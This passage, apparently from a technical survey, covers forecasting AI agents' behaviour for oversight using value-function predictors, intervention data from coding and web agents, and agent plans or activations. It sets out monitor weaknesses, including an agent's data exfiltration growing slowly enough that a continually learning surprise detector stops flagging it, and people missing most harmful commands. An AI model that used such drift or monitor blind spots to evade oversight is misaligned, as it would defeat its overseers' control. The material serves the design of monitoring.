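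The theorem does not cover neural networks or other learners that share weights between states, or the step-by-step TD update that Horde's demons use. Cheng and Weare expect that update to converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to happen. Solving all the equations at once avoids the slow convergence, but its memory use grows with the square of the number of features, which is a lot for a robot with thousands of them.

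The number of steps to wait before relying on another prediction also affects the error. In a 40-state version where the process moved less often, waiting about 30 steps gave the smallest error. Waiting one step provided little information because the process had usually not moved, and very long waits had the same problems as Monte Carlo.

### Runs that stop before the event

Many runs in a log are *censored*, meaning that they stop before the event has happened, perhaps because the recording ended or the agent is still working. Dropping them removes mostly long, uneventful runs and makes the event look closer than it is. Counting them as safe makes it look further away. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as death or engine failure, has methods for using them properly.

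Maystre and Russo (2022), in *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis*, combined survival analysis with TD learning. Let S(k|x) be the chance that the event has still not happened k steps after state x. Then

S(k|x) = Σ P(x′|x) S(k−1|x′)

which is the fixed-horizon recursion from the server example, with survival in place of breach.

Maystre and Russo's algorithm cuts each run into pairs of successive states. For one step ahead, the target is what happened. For longer horizons, the target is the model's current prediction from the second state of the pair, shifted by one step. The algorithm fits the model to these targets, calculates new targets and repeats until the model stops changing. A run that breaks off after 50 steps still provides 50 pairs. The fitted model predicts the whole distribution of the time to the event, up to a chosen horizon. They prove convergence only for a restricted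 class of models that excludes many commonly used ones, but they never saw the algorithm fail to converge.

Refitting the whole model each time is slow with a large neural network. Updating the network and its targets together is faster but can be unstable, because each change to the network also changes the targets it learns from. Vargas Vieyra and Frossard's *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) takes the targets from a second copy of the network that slowly follows the first. They tested this on simulated aircraft engines, Scania trucks, users of a music service and artificial data, at several starting times and horizons. The delayed copy gave the best result in 61 of 68 comparisons with the simpler of two kinds of network. It gave the best result in 42 with the more elaborate kind, where ordinary survival training did best in most of the truck comparisons.

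The length of the delay also mattered. On artificial runs of up to 100 steps, the model was scored on how well it ranked pairs of runs by which would end sooner, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.66 with no delay and 0.73 with a moderate delay. With a much longer delay, the score fell to 0.68 because the targets were out of date.

*Multi-state model with temporal-consistent survival analysis for homogeneous Markov chains* (Escobar-Bach, Popier and Sahin, 2026) extends the approach to events that may never happen. For a process with a finite number of states, the method estimates the probabilities of moving between states, then uses them to calculate the distribution of the hitting time and the probability that the process never reaches the event. It therefore works even when the mean hitting time is infinite. The estimated probabilities of moving between states do not depend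 on which states count as the event, so an overseer could reuse them for a question that somebody thinks of later. The theory assumes that the waiting time between moves has the same distribution in every state, which is unlikely to hold for most agents.

All this assumes that censored runs would have continued like other runs from the same state. That is reasonable if the run stopped because a disk was full, but not if a person may have stopped it because a breach was coming, as in the server example.

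### Learning about policies that the agent does not follow

Consider the question of how likely the server agent is to breach its memory limit if it starts no new jobs from now on. Suppose that in the log it starts a job on 80% of steps and holds off on 20%. Off-policy learning corrects for the mismatch with an *importance ratio*, which is the target policy's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's:

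ρ = π(a|s) / b(a|s)

Each step on which the agent held off gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each step on which it started a job gets 0. Monte Carlo multiplies these weights over the whole run. Ten holds in a row would occur only about once in ten million tries, and that run would have a weight of almost ten million. One-step TD uses one weight at a time, so it can learn from the fifth of the log where the agent held off.

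Ordinary TD's predictions can also grow without limit here. For example, a demon with a single weight w might predict w in state A and 2w in state B. The cumulant is always 0, so the correct prediction is 0 in both states. The discount is 0.9, the step size is 0.1, and the target policy goes from A to B and stays there.

On a step from A to B, the TD error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w, and w grows by 8%. On a step that stays in B, the error is 0.9 × 2w − 2w = −0.2w. The update is doubled in B because the prediction there is 2w, so w shrinks by 4%. An agent that follows the target policy spends nearly all its time in B, so w goes to 0, the correct value.

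Suppose the agent in the log instead goes back from B to A nine times out of ten. Those steps have a ratio of 0. When it stays in B, the ratio is 10 and w shrinks by 40%, which still averages 4% per visit to B. But the agent now visits A almost as often as B, so the 8% growth at A outweighs the shrinkage at B, and the weight grows by about 3.5% a round, forever. The ratios correct for the agent's choice of actions but not for how often it was in each state.

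Ordinary TD fails here because it treats the next prediction as a fixed target. On the step from A to B, the update raises A's prediction toward 1.8w, but it also raises w, so the target rises faster than the prediction. *Gradient-TD* methods account for this with a second set of weights, which learns to predict the TD error. They use these weights to subtract the effect of an update on the next state's prediction. In the example, once the second weight has settled, w shrinks by about 0.2% a round, which is stable but slow. The Horde team used a gradient-TD method called GQ(λ), which works for predictions that also specify the first action.

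Gradient-TD methods have strong convergence guarantees when predictions are weighted sums of features, but the theory is less complete for neural networks. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, extended the methods to networks that learn from several steps at a time, but the variants that worked best still lack a proof of convergence. An agent using one of these variants earned more reward than a standard agent on two simulated robot tasks and about as much on two others. These results do not measure how accurate the predictions were. Elelimy and colleagues also warn that importance ratios over several steps can add enough noise to worsen performance.

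Most deep reinforcement learning still uses ordinary TD, according to *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ordinary TD is usually good enough for an overseer who asks only about the agent's present policy. What-if questions about other policies need more care, and a sudden jump in a forecast may mean that the learner has become unstable rather than that the agent has become dangerous.

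### Thousands of predictions on one robot

After Horde, the same group tested how many demons one robot could run. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) takes the word *nexting* from psychology, where it means continually predicting what will happen to oneself next. The Critterbot followed the walls of a two-metre pen with a lamp at one side, taking about 40 seconds per lap and choosing a random action 5% of the time. It learned 2,160 predictions about its 53 sensors and some of the features the program computed from them, each over a timescale of about 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 8 seconds.

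All the demons used the same 6,065 features and the same learning settings. One round of updates took 55 milliseconds on a laptop, and the robot acted every 100 milliseconds, so the learning kept up. Most of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes. By the end of the recording, after more than three hours, the eight-second forecast of a light sensor was almost as accurate as a forecast using the best weights the team could calculate afterwards from the full log. The predictions rose before the robot reached the lamp and fell before it had passed.

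Every nexting question was about the policy that the robot was following. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) then covered predictions about other policies. While moving largely at random, the robot learned 795 predictions about what each sensor would read if the robot kept driving forward, reversing, turning one way, turning the other way or standing still. To check the predictions, the team regularly interrupted the random behaviour and had the robot follow one of these policies for five seconds. These tests made up half of the data from the 7.3-hour run. On average, the predictions explained a substantial part of the variation in what followed. None diverged in this run, but some had diverged in earlier runs with larger step sizes, even with a gradient-TD method.

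White and colleagues then replaced the five policies with a thousand randomly generated ones and asked one question about each. A desktop computer completed each round in 85 milliseconds. There was no time to try out a thousand policies, so they measured progress by how consistent the predictions were with one another rather than by comparing them with outcomes. The experiment therefore showed that a desktop computer can handle the computation, but it is much weaker evidence that the predictions were right.

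All these predictions concerned one small robot in a pen and reached at most about eight seconds ahead. An overseer would often want predictions that reach hours ahead. These would take no more computation per step, but the robot would experience far fewer independent examples of each outcome, and the features would have to include the information needed to predict that far ahead.

Instead of using one learner per policy, *Massively Scaling Explicit Policy-conditioned Value Functions* (2025) trains a single network that takes a description of the policy as an extra input. The description can be the policy's weights or the actions it chooses in a fixed set of test situations. In principle, an overseer could give such a network the latest version of an agent and get a forecast before that version had done anything. The network would first need examples of many policies and their outcomes, which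 few overseers have.

### Predictions at a drinking-water plant

The best test of long-running predictions outside a laboratory comes from a plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, that turns river water into drinking water. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) used a year of readings from 480 sensors, logged once a second. No learning agent controlled the plant, so the predictions were about how it ran under its operators and existing schedule.

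The data change for many reasons. The river freezes in winter and turns muddy when the snow melts. Sensors get dirty, and their readings jump when somebody cleans them. Several times a day the plant runs water backwards through its filters, which changes nearly every reading. Many of these causes, such as the weather upstream, never appear in the log.

Janjua and colleagues gave a neural network readings from the 185 sensors that varied, a fading average of each sensor's past values, and a code for what the plant was doing. They first trained it with many passes through older data from the log. The network then went through newer data in order, predicting at every step and learning from each step once. This second phase replayed logged data rather than running live at the plant, but the network had no access to later data when it made a prediction. They chose the step size for this phase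 by rehearsing it on data from between the training and test periods.

When the network was trained on four days of data and tested on the following day, it predicted well without further learning. A harder test used readings taken ten seconds apart. The team trained two copies of the network on data from 1 to 23 November, used the last week of November to choose settings, and tested both copies on the first week of December. One copy was frozen after training, while the other kept learning. Both copies predicted the temperature of the incoming water and the pressure on the filter membrane about 17 minutes ahead.

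Both copies started the week far from the correct values. The learning copy soon got close to them and stayed there for the rest of the week, while the frozen copy did not adjust. The published curves cover only two sensors in one week, so they show that a frozen predictor can become inaccurate within days, but not how quickly this happens in general.

Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, used a longer log from the same plant. They trained a predictor on six months of data and let it continue learning at different learning rates in test periods that began one week, one month and three months after the end of their year of training data. Very small learning rates did well in the first period but worse in the later ones, because the predictor had more to relearn.

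To find the right speed in advance, Coblin and colleagues built a simulator of the plant from the other six months of the log. It finds past moments similar to the present one, continues with what followed them, and repeats this to generate a long artificial recording for testing learning rates. When they built one from a single week of data, it generally ranked the rates correctly. Over the longer gaps, it correctly showed that some relearning would be needed, but it could not reproduce the change that a particular month would bring. An overseer who sets a learning rate before deployment is therefore partly guessing how fast conditions will change.

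### Frozen or still learning

At the water plant, continued learning was clearly better. The changes came from the river and the equipment, and there is no reason to want a predictor whose errors rise in winter. When the predictions are about an AI agent, the change may come from the agent, and it may be what the overseer needs to notice. The plant studies could not test this, so the argument that follows rests on reasoning, not experimental results.

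Suppose an agent sends 0.1 megabytes more data out of a company's network at each step than at the step before. A demon predicts the next reading and corrects a hundredth of its error per step. Its forecast falls behind, but the gap settles at 0.1/0.01 = 10 megabytes. After 10,000 steps, the agent is sending 1,000 megabytes more per step than it did at the start, and the demon is still wrong by only 10, whereas a frozen demon would be wrong by 1,000. If the traffic normally varies by 20 megabytes, nobody looking at the learning demon's errors would notice the increase.

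Whether continued learning helps depends on what triggers the alarm. It helps if the overseer acts when the forecast crosses a limit, such as a 5% chance of a breach within ten steps, because the forecast rises as the agent becomes more reckless. If the overseer instead acts on surprise, the gap between forecast and outcome, continued learning gradually removes the signal. A fixed limit on the forecast is therefore safer than a comparison with last week's forecasts, because those would slowly come to reflect the new behaviour too.

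Learning from a brief disturbance can also make a predictor less accurate afterwards. During the nexting experiment, the Critterbot's motors overheated and it stopped beside the lamp to cool down. The demons that were learning online began to predict the light poorly and needed further laps to recover. A short episode of strange behaviour could similarly distort the forecasts for an agent's ordinary work.

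Keeping a frozen copy of a prediction alongside the learning one takes little computation, since the frozen copy needs no updates. When the two disagree, something has changed since the freeze, but the disagreement does not show whether it was the agent or its surroundings. Predictions about a fixed policy can help tell these apart. For example, how long the robot would take to stop if it braked now depends on the floor and the motors, not on how the robot has been choosing to drive. If the log still contains enough braking to keep that prediction current, and it stays steady while the prediction for the agent's present policy changes, the agent's behaviour is the more likely cause.

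An overseer could also keep the predictor frozen between scheduled updates and have a person review the new data before each one. The forecasts would then be somewhat stale towards the end of each period, and much more so if the developer replaced the agent's underlying model mid-period. The reviewer would also decide which behaviour the predictor should learn to expect. They would have to look for slow changes across several periods, because a drift like the one in the network traffic may be too small to notice in one batch.

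## Predicting when a person will step in

In the server example, a person's intervention interfered with forecasting a breach, but the intervention can also be the event to predict. The question then has the same form as the one about the household robot and the stove. The cumulant is 1 on the step where a person interrupts, corrects or takes over from the agent, and the answer is the chance that this happens before the task ends.

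An advantage of predicting when a person will step in is that nobody has to define bad behaviour first. People often find out what they object to by watching an agent do it. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who ask an agent to buy toothpaste and don't think to name a brand until they see the agent choosing the wrong one. A record of such moments therefore includes standards that nobody has written down.

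A record of interventions also contains many rules that people did state. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, extracted 16,118 episodes of developers pushing back against coding agents from 20,574 working sessions. In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. Gaps in the request caused 44% of those misreadings, as when an agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling. In the largest group, 38% of the episodes, the agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated. An overseer could have written questions about many of those constraints without a record of interventions.

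### Modelling a supervisor's sense of danger

*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) uses a supervisor's interventions to infer what the supervisor believes about a robot. It starts from the control theory idea of a *safe set*, which contains the states from which a robot can still avoid every obstacle, whatever disturbances it meets. A value function V gives the margin. For example, V(x) might be the closest the robot would come to an obstacle if it started in state x, steered as well as possible and met the worst disturbances. V reduces the future to one number per state, as a general value function does, but it isn't one because it takes the smallest value along a path instead of a sum.

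The model supposes that a supervisor does a rough version of this calculation in their head, perhaps with a mistaken idea of how the robot moves. Someone who thinks the robot turns more slowly than it does will see the margin disappear sooner and step in earlier. If V_S is the supervisor's own value function, they step in when

V_S(x) = μ + w

where μ is the margin they like to keep and w is random noise, with mean 0 and variance σ², from misjudgement or slow reactions.

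To fit the model, McPherson and colleagues take a candidate value function and calculate its value at each state where the person stepped in. The best estimates of μ and σ² are the mean and variance of these values. With these estimates, the likelihood of p interventions is (2πeσ²)^(−p/2), so the candidate whose values vary least fits best. For example, if three interventions have values of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 under one candidate and 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 under another, the first fits better. The candidates in the experiment differed only in how sharply the supervisor believed the robot could turn.

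Twelve people took part, and the analysis covers 11 of them. They first drove a simulated robot for a minute, then watched robots heading for an obstacle and chose when to intervene. Finally, they supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with obstacles. A robot had a 20% chance of failing to detect an obstacle, and the person had to remove any they missed. Removing an obstacle that the robots had detected counted as a false positive. One team began to swerve at the edge of the true safe set, one at the edge of the safe set fitted to that person, and one as if each obstacle were twice its size.

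| Safe set the robots used | False positives per trial | Relative to standard | Relative to standard, as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Fitted to the supervisor | 7.31 | 58% | 55% |
| Standard with enlarged obstacles | 4.68 | 37% | 29% |

The predictions use the share of interventions recorded in the earlier phase that fell inside each safe set, where the robots would not yet have begun to swerve. They were close to what happened, which is good evidence that people step in at a fairly consistent margin. The case for fitting a model to each person is weaker. The fitted set produced significantly fewer false positives than the standard one (p = 0.0328), but it did not differ significantly from enlarging the obstacles or significantly increase trust.

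The model also assumes that the supervisor always steps in before the robot is in real danger, and the experiment excluded people whose fitted sets broke this assumption. The model can therefore explain unnecessary interventions but not missed ones. It relies on a state of three numbers, the robot's position and heading, with known laws of motion, and an agent on a web page has no comparable description.

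### Step-by-step prediction for web agents

Guo and colleagues replaced the explicit model with a trained one. Twenty people each did 20 browser tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and the person could pause it or take over at any time. Some stepped in to correct errors or enforce a preference, and others to handle things the agent couldn't, such as captchas. A few took over before anything had gone wrong, usually on tasks they had already needed to repeat.

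Before each of the agent's actions, a model receives the history, a screenshot, the structure of the page and the proposed action, and outputs either "ask the user" or "continue". In the terms used for the server agent, this question has a horizon of one step. The agent can use the answer to decide when to ask, but an overseer has almost no time between the warning and the event.

One measure, a timing score between 0 and 1, gives credit for flagging the exact step where the person stepped in and subtracts a penalty for each earlier false alarm. The penalty grows with the square of how many steps early the alarm is, so a false alarm five steps early gets 25 times the penalty of one a step early. This suits an agent that should not pester its user, but an overseer might prefer the earlier alarm.

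| Predictor | Step accuracy | Interventions caught | Alarms that were right | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 85.3% | 0% | none raised | 0 |
| Always predicts one | 14.7% | 100% | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 23.9% | 91.9% | 15.4% | 0.187 |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 85.3% | 21.6% | 50.0% | 0.303 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 32.4% | 17.9% | 0.293 |
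| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 64.1% | 56.8% | 22.1% | 0.243 |

Training on the recorded tasks raised the accuracy of two openly available models by 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points. Gemma, the better of the two, improved mainly because it stopped flagging almost every step. On a test set of 251 steps with 37 interventions, the trained Gemma predicted eight of the interventions and raised eight false alarms, which gave it exactly the same accuracy as a predictor that never raises an alarm. Its timing score was the best in the comparison, but only slightly ahead of that of Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not trained on these data. The general models in the comparison are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

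Guo and colleagues also sorted their participants into four groups by how often and how late they stepped in, how much they did, and whether they handed control back. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, then usually finished the job themselves. "Hands-on" users alternated with the agent throughout, while "collaborative" users made short corrections and handed control back. "Hands-off" users hardly ever stepped in, and the researchers left them out of both training and testing. The published accuracy therefore applies only to people who intervene. An overseer who wants a forecast for everyone has to decide how to interpret a hands-off user's lack of intervention, and cannot tell from the log whether the user was satisfied or had stopped looking.

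Models tuned to one group generally did best on that group. The exception was the takeover group, where the hands-on model did better, but that group had only 11 intervention steps. In a live test, an agent that asked for help only when the model expected an intervention got ratings 36.8% higher than the original agent's. Only four of the 16 participants had used both versions, so differences between participants may explain some of the improvement.

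### How often people interrupt deployed agents

The best figures on interruptions come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used the company's own agent, Claude Code, for around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate of 4.5% among open-source developers who agreed to share their sessions. In about 46% of turns, those developers pushed back after the agent had finished, so a demon that counts only interruptions would miss about nine tenths of the objections.

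Alarms are less reliable when people rarely step in. Suppose the trained Gemma model caught the same share of interventions as in the test and raised false alarms on the same share of other steps, but people stepped in on only 4.5% of steps. About one alarm in five would be right, compared with one in two in the test. The rate of interventions per action is lower still, because a turn can include many actions. If a turn has ten actions, each equally likely to be interrupted, a rate of 4.5% per turn is less than 0.5% per action.

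The base rate also changes over time. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A predictor trained in August would probably have predicted too many interventions in December.

### What an intervention does and does not mean

Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 would do harm. People stop 14 of the harmful actions, and they also stop 1% of the harmless ones for other reasons.

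| | Stopped by a person | Allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 14 | 86 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 |

Only one in eight stops is related to harm. A perfect predictor of interventions would put the chance of a stop at 14% for a harmful action and 1% for a harmless one. That difference is useful, but the predictor would still correctly predict that people will let most harmful actions through.

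The 14% is close to a measured figure. In a study that Anthropic commissioned for *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission for its actions. When one prompt contained a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% of testers blocked it. They may have cared less than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing such prompts with an automated check. But the testers were shown the command and had to answer yes or no. Someone who had to notice it in a stream of activity might well do worse.

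Security flaws are also easy to miss. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code that developers committed. When the agent had written more than 99% of the code, the code introduced 0.47 flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when the developer and the agent had written it together. Yet users pushed back at about the same rate in both cases.

Harmless stops like the 99 in the example also happen in practice. According to Anthropic, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 19%, users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. A demon trained on all of these together may predict a stop because the agent is slow.

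People also become less vigilant as a session goes on. In the study with planted commands, testers blocked about 17% of them early on but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the catch rate in the example fell from 14% to 5%, total stops would drop only from 113 to 104. An overseer watching the overall rate would hardly notice, although people would be catching only about a third as many harmful actions.

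Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. They may also be attempting harder tasks. Either way, an interruption by an experienced user means something different from one by a beginner.

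Finally, as in the server example, when a person stops an action, there is no record of what it would have done. Suppose the 14 harmful actions that people stopped were all attempts to delete a database, and that people stopped every such attempt. The log then contains no harmful deletions. A demon that learns the chance of harm from recorded outcomes would rate deletions as safe because people always prevent them.

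### Asking whether stepping in would help

An overseer can avoid some of these faults by instead predicting whether an intervention would improve the outcome. In terms of value functions, this is the chance of success if somebody steps in minus the chance if the agent carries on, both predicted from the same state.

In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make this judgement for coding agents. Their *sentinel* checks each action before the agent carries it out. It can allow the action, send the agent back with a suggestion, or pause until a person supplies missing information or authorisation.

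To label the training data, GPT-5.5, a large language model, read each proposed action and what followed, then judged whether stepping in would have made the agent more likely to complete the task. If the agent was already fixing its own mistake, the correct label was to allow the action. A larger "teacher" model then learned to choose between allowing and intervening, with the later events included in its input. The sentinel learned from both the labels and the teacher, but its input contained only the past and the proposed action. It copied the teacher only where the teacher was right and the later events had increased the teacher's confidence in the correct answer.

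On a set of 50 programming tasks, the larger of two sentinels raised the number that one agent solved from 15 to 22. Without the teacher, the agent solved 17. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of the sentinel's 242 interventions beneficial, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. With a stronger agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the number solved rose from 30 to 33. The samples are small, and the results are sensitive to details. When the researchers reused some of the sentinel's earlier calculations to save time, which should have made almost no difference, the first agent solved 18 tasks instead of 22.

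The log still records only one of the two futures, so the label is a judgement about the other rather than a measured difference, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The question also concerns task completion, so if an action finishes the job but damages something else, the labelling rules give no reason to send the agent back, although missing authorisation may justify a pause. For oversight, the outcome in both predictions would have to include such damage.

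### Repairing the record

Overseers who keep the intervention label can ask people why they stepped in. Prompting them at the moment of the stop is most direct, but it interrupts them again, and they may click through the prompt. Overseers can instead infer the reason later from the log, which is less intrusive but also less certain. Tang and colleagues had two experts label the causes of 100 episodes, and the experts agreed on 65%. A language model matched the experts' final labels on 72%.

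If the reason for each stop is recorded, the bank can have a separate question for each cause, such as the chance that a person corrects an error or loses patience. Each demon then has fewer examples to learn from. In the example with 10,000 actions, the demon for harmful actions would have 14 stops instead of 113. Splitting the data again by type of user would leave some groups with almost no examples, as happened with the takeover group.

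Reasons for stopping don't cover the harms that nobody stopped, so somebody has to review a sample of the actions that went ahead. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about nine harmful ones, and the reviewers would have to be more careful than the original users to find them. Reviewing only the suspicious cases takes less work but corrects only one kind of error. Zhao and colleagues had people review 2,252 moments that GPT-5.5 had marked for intervention, and the reviewers rejected 25.3%. This review removed needless interventions from the training data but did not include a search for missed ones.

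Planted tests are another way to estimate how many dangerous commands people miss. If users catch 14% of the planted commands and 14 real ones, there were probably about 100 real ones. Chance alone makes that estimate uncertain by about 25 either way, and the estimate assumes that planted commands are as easy to notice as real ones. The tests also use up some of the attention that users need to catch real commands.

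To find out what a stopped action would have done, an overseer could let a copy of the agent carry it out in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. This is feasible for deleting a test database but much harder for emailing a customer, because somebody would have to simulate the customer's reply.

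## Choosing what the predictor can see

After choosing a question, an overseer has to decide what information to give the demon that answers it. The usual starting point is the log of what the agent observed and did. An overseer with access to the agent's program can add the agent's activations, its plan if it makes an explicit one, or the results of running a copy of the agent in a simulator.

A predictor can learn quite a lot about an agent from a log of its actions alone. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) presents ROTE, a method that generates short Python programs that might explain an agent's past moves, gives more weight to the ones that fit, and uses them to predict the next move. In one illustration, after a robot picks up a toy, ROTE needs a few more moves before it can predict whether the robot will tidy the toy away in the bedroom or put it on a chair in the living room.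 If the robot has already planned its route, a predictor that could read the plan could make that prediction without waiting for those moves.

### Predicting four agents at Sokoban

Chung and colleagues compared these inputs directly. Their agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character in a small maze must push four boxes onto four marked squares. The character can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. The researchers trained four kinds of agent for 25 million steps each. Two of them plan with a *world model*, a learned simulation of how the game responds to each move.

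| Agent | How it chooses a move | What the predictor could see of this |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches possible futures in a world model, using a fixed search procedure | The line of play that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Searches in a world model, and learns how to search | Every line of play it tried, with a summary of the search |
| DRC | Runs a recurrent network several times per move, with no world model, but plays better when given longer to compute | The network's activations after each run |
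| IMPALA | Runs an ordinary network once per move | The activations of the last image-processing layer |

They then trained separate networks to predict each finished agent, using 1,000 to 50,000 steps of its play, and tested them on another 10,000 steps. One task was to predict the agent's next five moves, with no credit unless all five were right. For the other, the researchers painted a random empty square blue, which made no difference to the game, and had the networks predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps.

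With 50,000 training steps and only the current board and move as input, the predictor for MuZero got all five moves right 40% of the time. Adding MuZero's plan to the input raised this to 87%. If mistakes on different moves were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans gave a similar gain, and both agents' plans also improved the event forecasts. MuZero searches again at every step, so it may depart from its plan.

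For DRC and IMPALA, seeing the activations helped moderately with the five moves and not at all with the blue square. Chung and colleagues suggest that the activations may have helped because they contain something like a plan, or only because they describe the current board in a form that is easier to learn from. IMPALA's activations helped even though it shows no sign of planning, so the second explanation probably accounts for at least some of the gain.

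The researchers also tried simulation on DRC and IMPALA. They trained a world model alongside each agent, ran the agent inside it for five steps, and gave the predictor the result. On both tasks, this worked better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. The world model was so close to the real game that the simulated agent did almost exactly what the real one did next.

Few overseers will have a simulation that good, so Chung and colleagues repeated the tests with world models they had made worse in three ways. Some were smaller, some randomly replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with doing nothing, and some displayed the character up to one step away from its true position. Five-move predictions generally lost less accuracy with plans than with simulations. An agent that plans with a faulty model still tends to follow its plan. But running an agent inside a faulty model can present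 it with boards unlike any in its training, and it may behave in ways it never would in the real game. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) likewise found that MuZero's model becomes inaccurate as it looks further ahead, yet the agent still plays well because its search corrects for the errors.

Neither method was consistently more robust for the blue square. Knowing the agent's next moves helps little if the model can't predict where they lead, and the blue square disappeared entirely from the shrunken model's predicted boards. These tests used one game and, for the faulty models, one trained agent of each kind.

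The best input therefore depends on how well the overseer can reproduce the agent's surroundings. Simulation requires a model of everything the agent takes in, which Chung and colleagues consider impractical for inputs like the images from a self-driving car's cameras. An agent that edits files is much easier to simulate, because the overseer can copy the files instead of learning a model of them.

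### What an agent leaves out

Chung and colleagues think the activations failed to help with the blue square because the square had no effect on reward, so DRC and IMPALA may not have kept track of it. In support of this, the predictor's event forecasts improved slightly when it could also see IMPALA's earlier layers, probably because those layers still contained the square's colour.

MuZero and Thinker might have had the same problem, but as a precaution the researchers added a penalty to the world model's training for every difference between the predicted board and the real one, including differences unrelated to reward. The penalty did not make the agents play worse, and the researchers did not need to know in advance which event they would ask about. An overseer who can influence how an agent is built could ask for the same penalty.

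Without that influence, an overseer should expect the agent's activations to lack some of the information a probe needs. Suppose the server agent's reward has never depended on who owns a file. The agent's activations may show that it is about to delete a directory, but not that the directory belongs to another team. A probe for "about to delete someone else's files" could then fail, however much data the overseer trains it on.

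The missing information doesn't always have to come from the agent. In the Sokoban tests, every predictor received the current board, which showed the blue square. With DRC and IMPALA, the predictor had to infer whether the agent's path would cross the square, whereas the planners' predicted boards showed the character arriving there. An overseer could instead read only the path from the agent and compare it with a separate map of hazards, or compare the directory with a separate list of owners.

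What an agent represents also depends on how it was trained. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compares two networks that had the same architecture, apart from their outputs, and were trained to solve the same maze. One used DQN, which learns the value of each action, and the other used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. DQN's activations were similar in positions that were equivalent under the maze's symmetries, which also had the same value, while PPO's were similar in positions that required the same move. A third method, which learns values but collects its data the way PPO does, produced the same pattern as DQN, so the difference comes from what each method learns to compute.

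Both agents reached the goal reliably, so an overseer could not have detected this difference from their success. A probe for how close the agent is to its goal might work well on the first network and poorly on the second. Halvagal and colleagues measured how similar the activations were and did not train such a probe, but they found that PPO's value estimates were less accurate than DQN's.

### Building the predictions into the choice

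A designer can avoid having to search a finished network by building an agent that has to use readable predictions to choose its actions. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, call their version the *embedded self-prediction* (ESP) model. The designer picks features that people understand, such as fuel use or a safe landing. One network predicts a general value function for each feature, with the agent's own policy as the target policy. A second network, the *combining function* C, turns this list of predictions into a single value for the action:

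Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Q_F is the list of predictions. The agent takes the action with the highest Q. The definition is circular because the predictions are about a policy that is computed from those predictions.

To train both networks together, Lin and colleagues adapted DQN. The agent usually takes the action it rates highest but sometimes a random one, and it stores each step with its reward r and features F. The algorithm then repeatedly draws a batch of stored steps. For each one, it uses an older copy of both networks to find the best action a* in the next state s′, and moves the current networks toward two targets:

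Q_F(s, a) → F + γ Q_F,old(s′, a*)

C(Q_F(s, a)) → r + β Q_old(s′, a*)

Both are temporal-difference updates, with γ as the discount for features and β as the discount for reward. The second update changes only the combining function. If it also changed the predictions, training could gradually turn the "fuel use" prediction into whatever number was most useful for predicting reward. Every K updates, the algorithm replaces the older copy with the current networks.

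Lin and colleagues proved that a version with tables instead of neural networks converges. In this version, the combining function rounds the list of predictions and looks up a value for it. The main condition, *Bellman sufficiency*, is that if one exact round of updating puts the predictions for two actions in the same table entry, it must also give the actions equal values, even if they are taken in different states. The features therefore have to capture every difference that matters for reward. If a spacecraft's only feature were fuel use, a safe landing and a crash that burned the same fuel would share an entry, and the agent could not learn to prefer the landing.

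If this condition and the standard ones for Q-learning hold, the policy converges to the best possible one. For any chosen margin, a large enough K also brings the predictions within that margin of their correct values. Whether a stronger result holds when K is 1 is an open problem. The proof does not extend to neural networks.

### Why the explanation adds up

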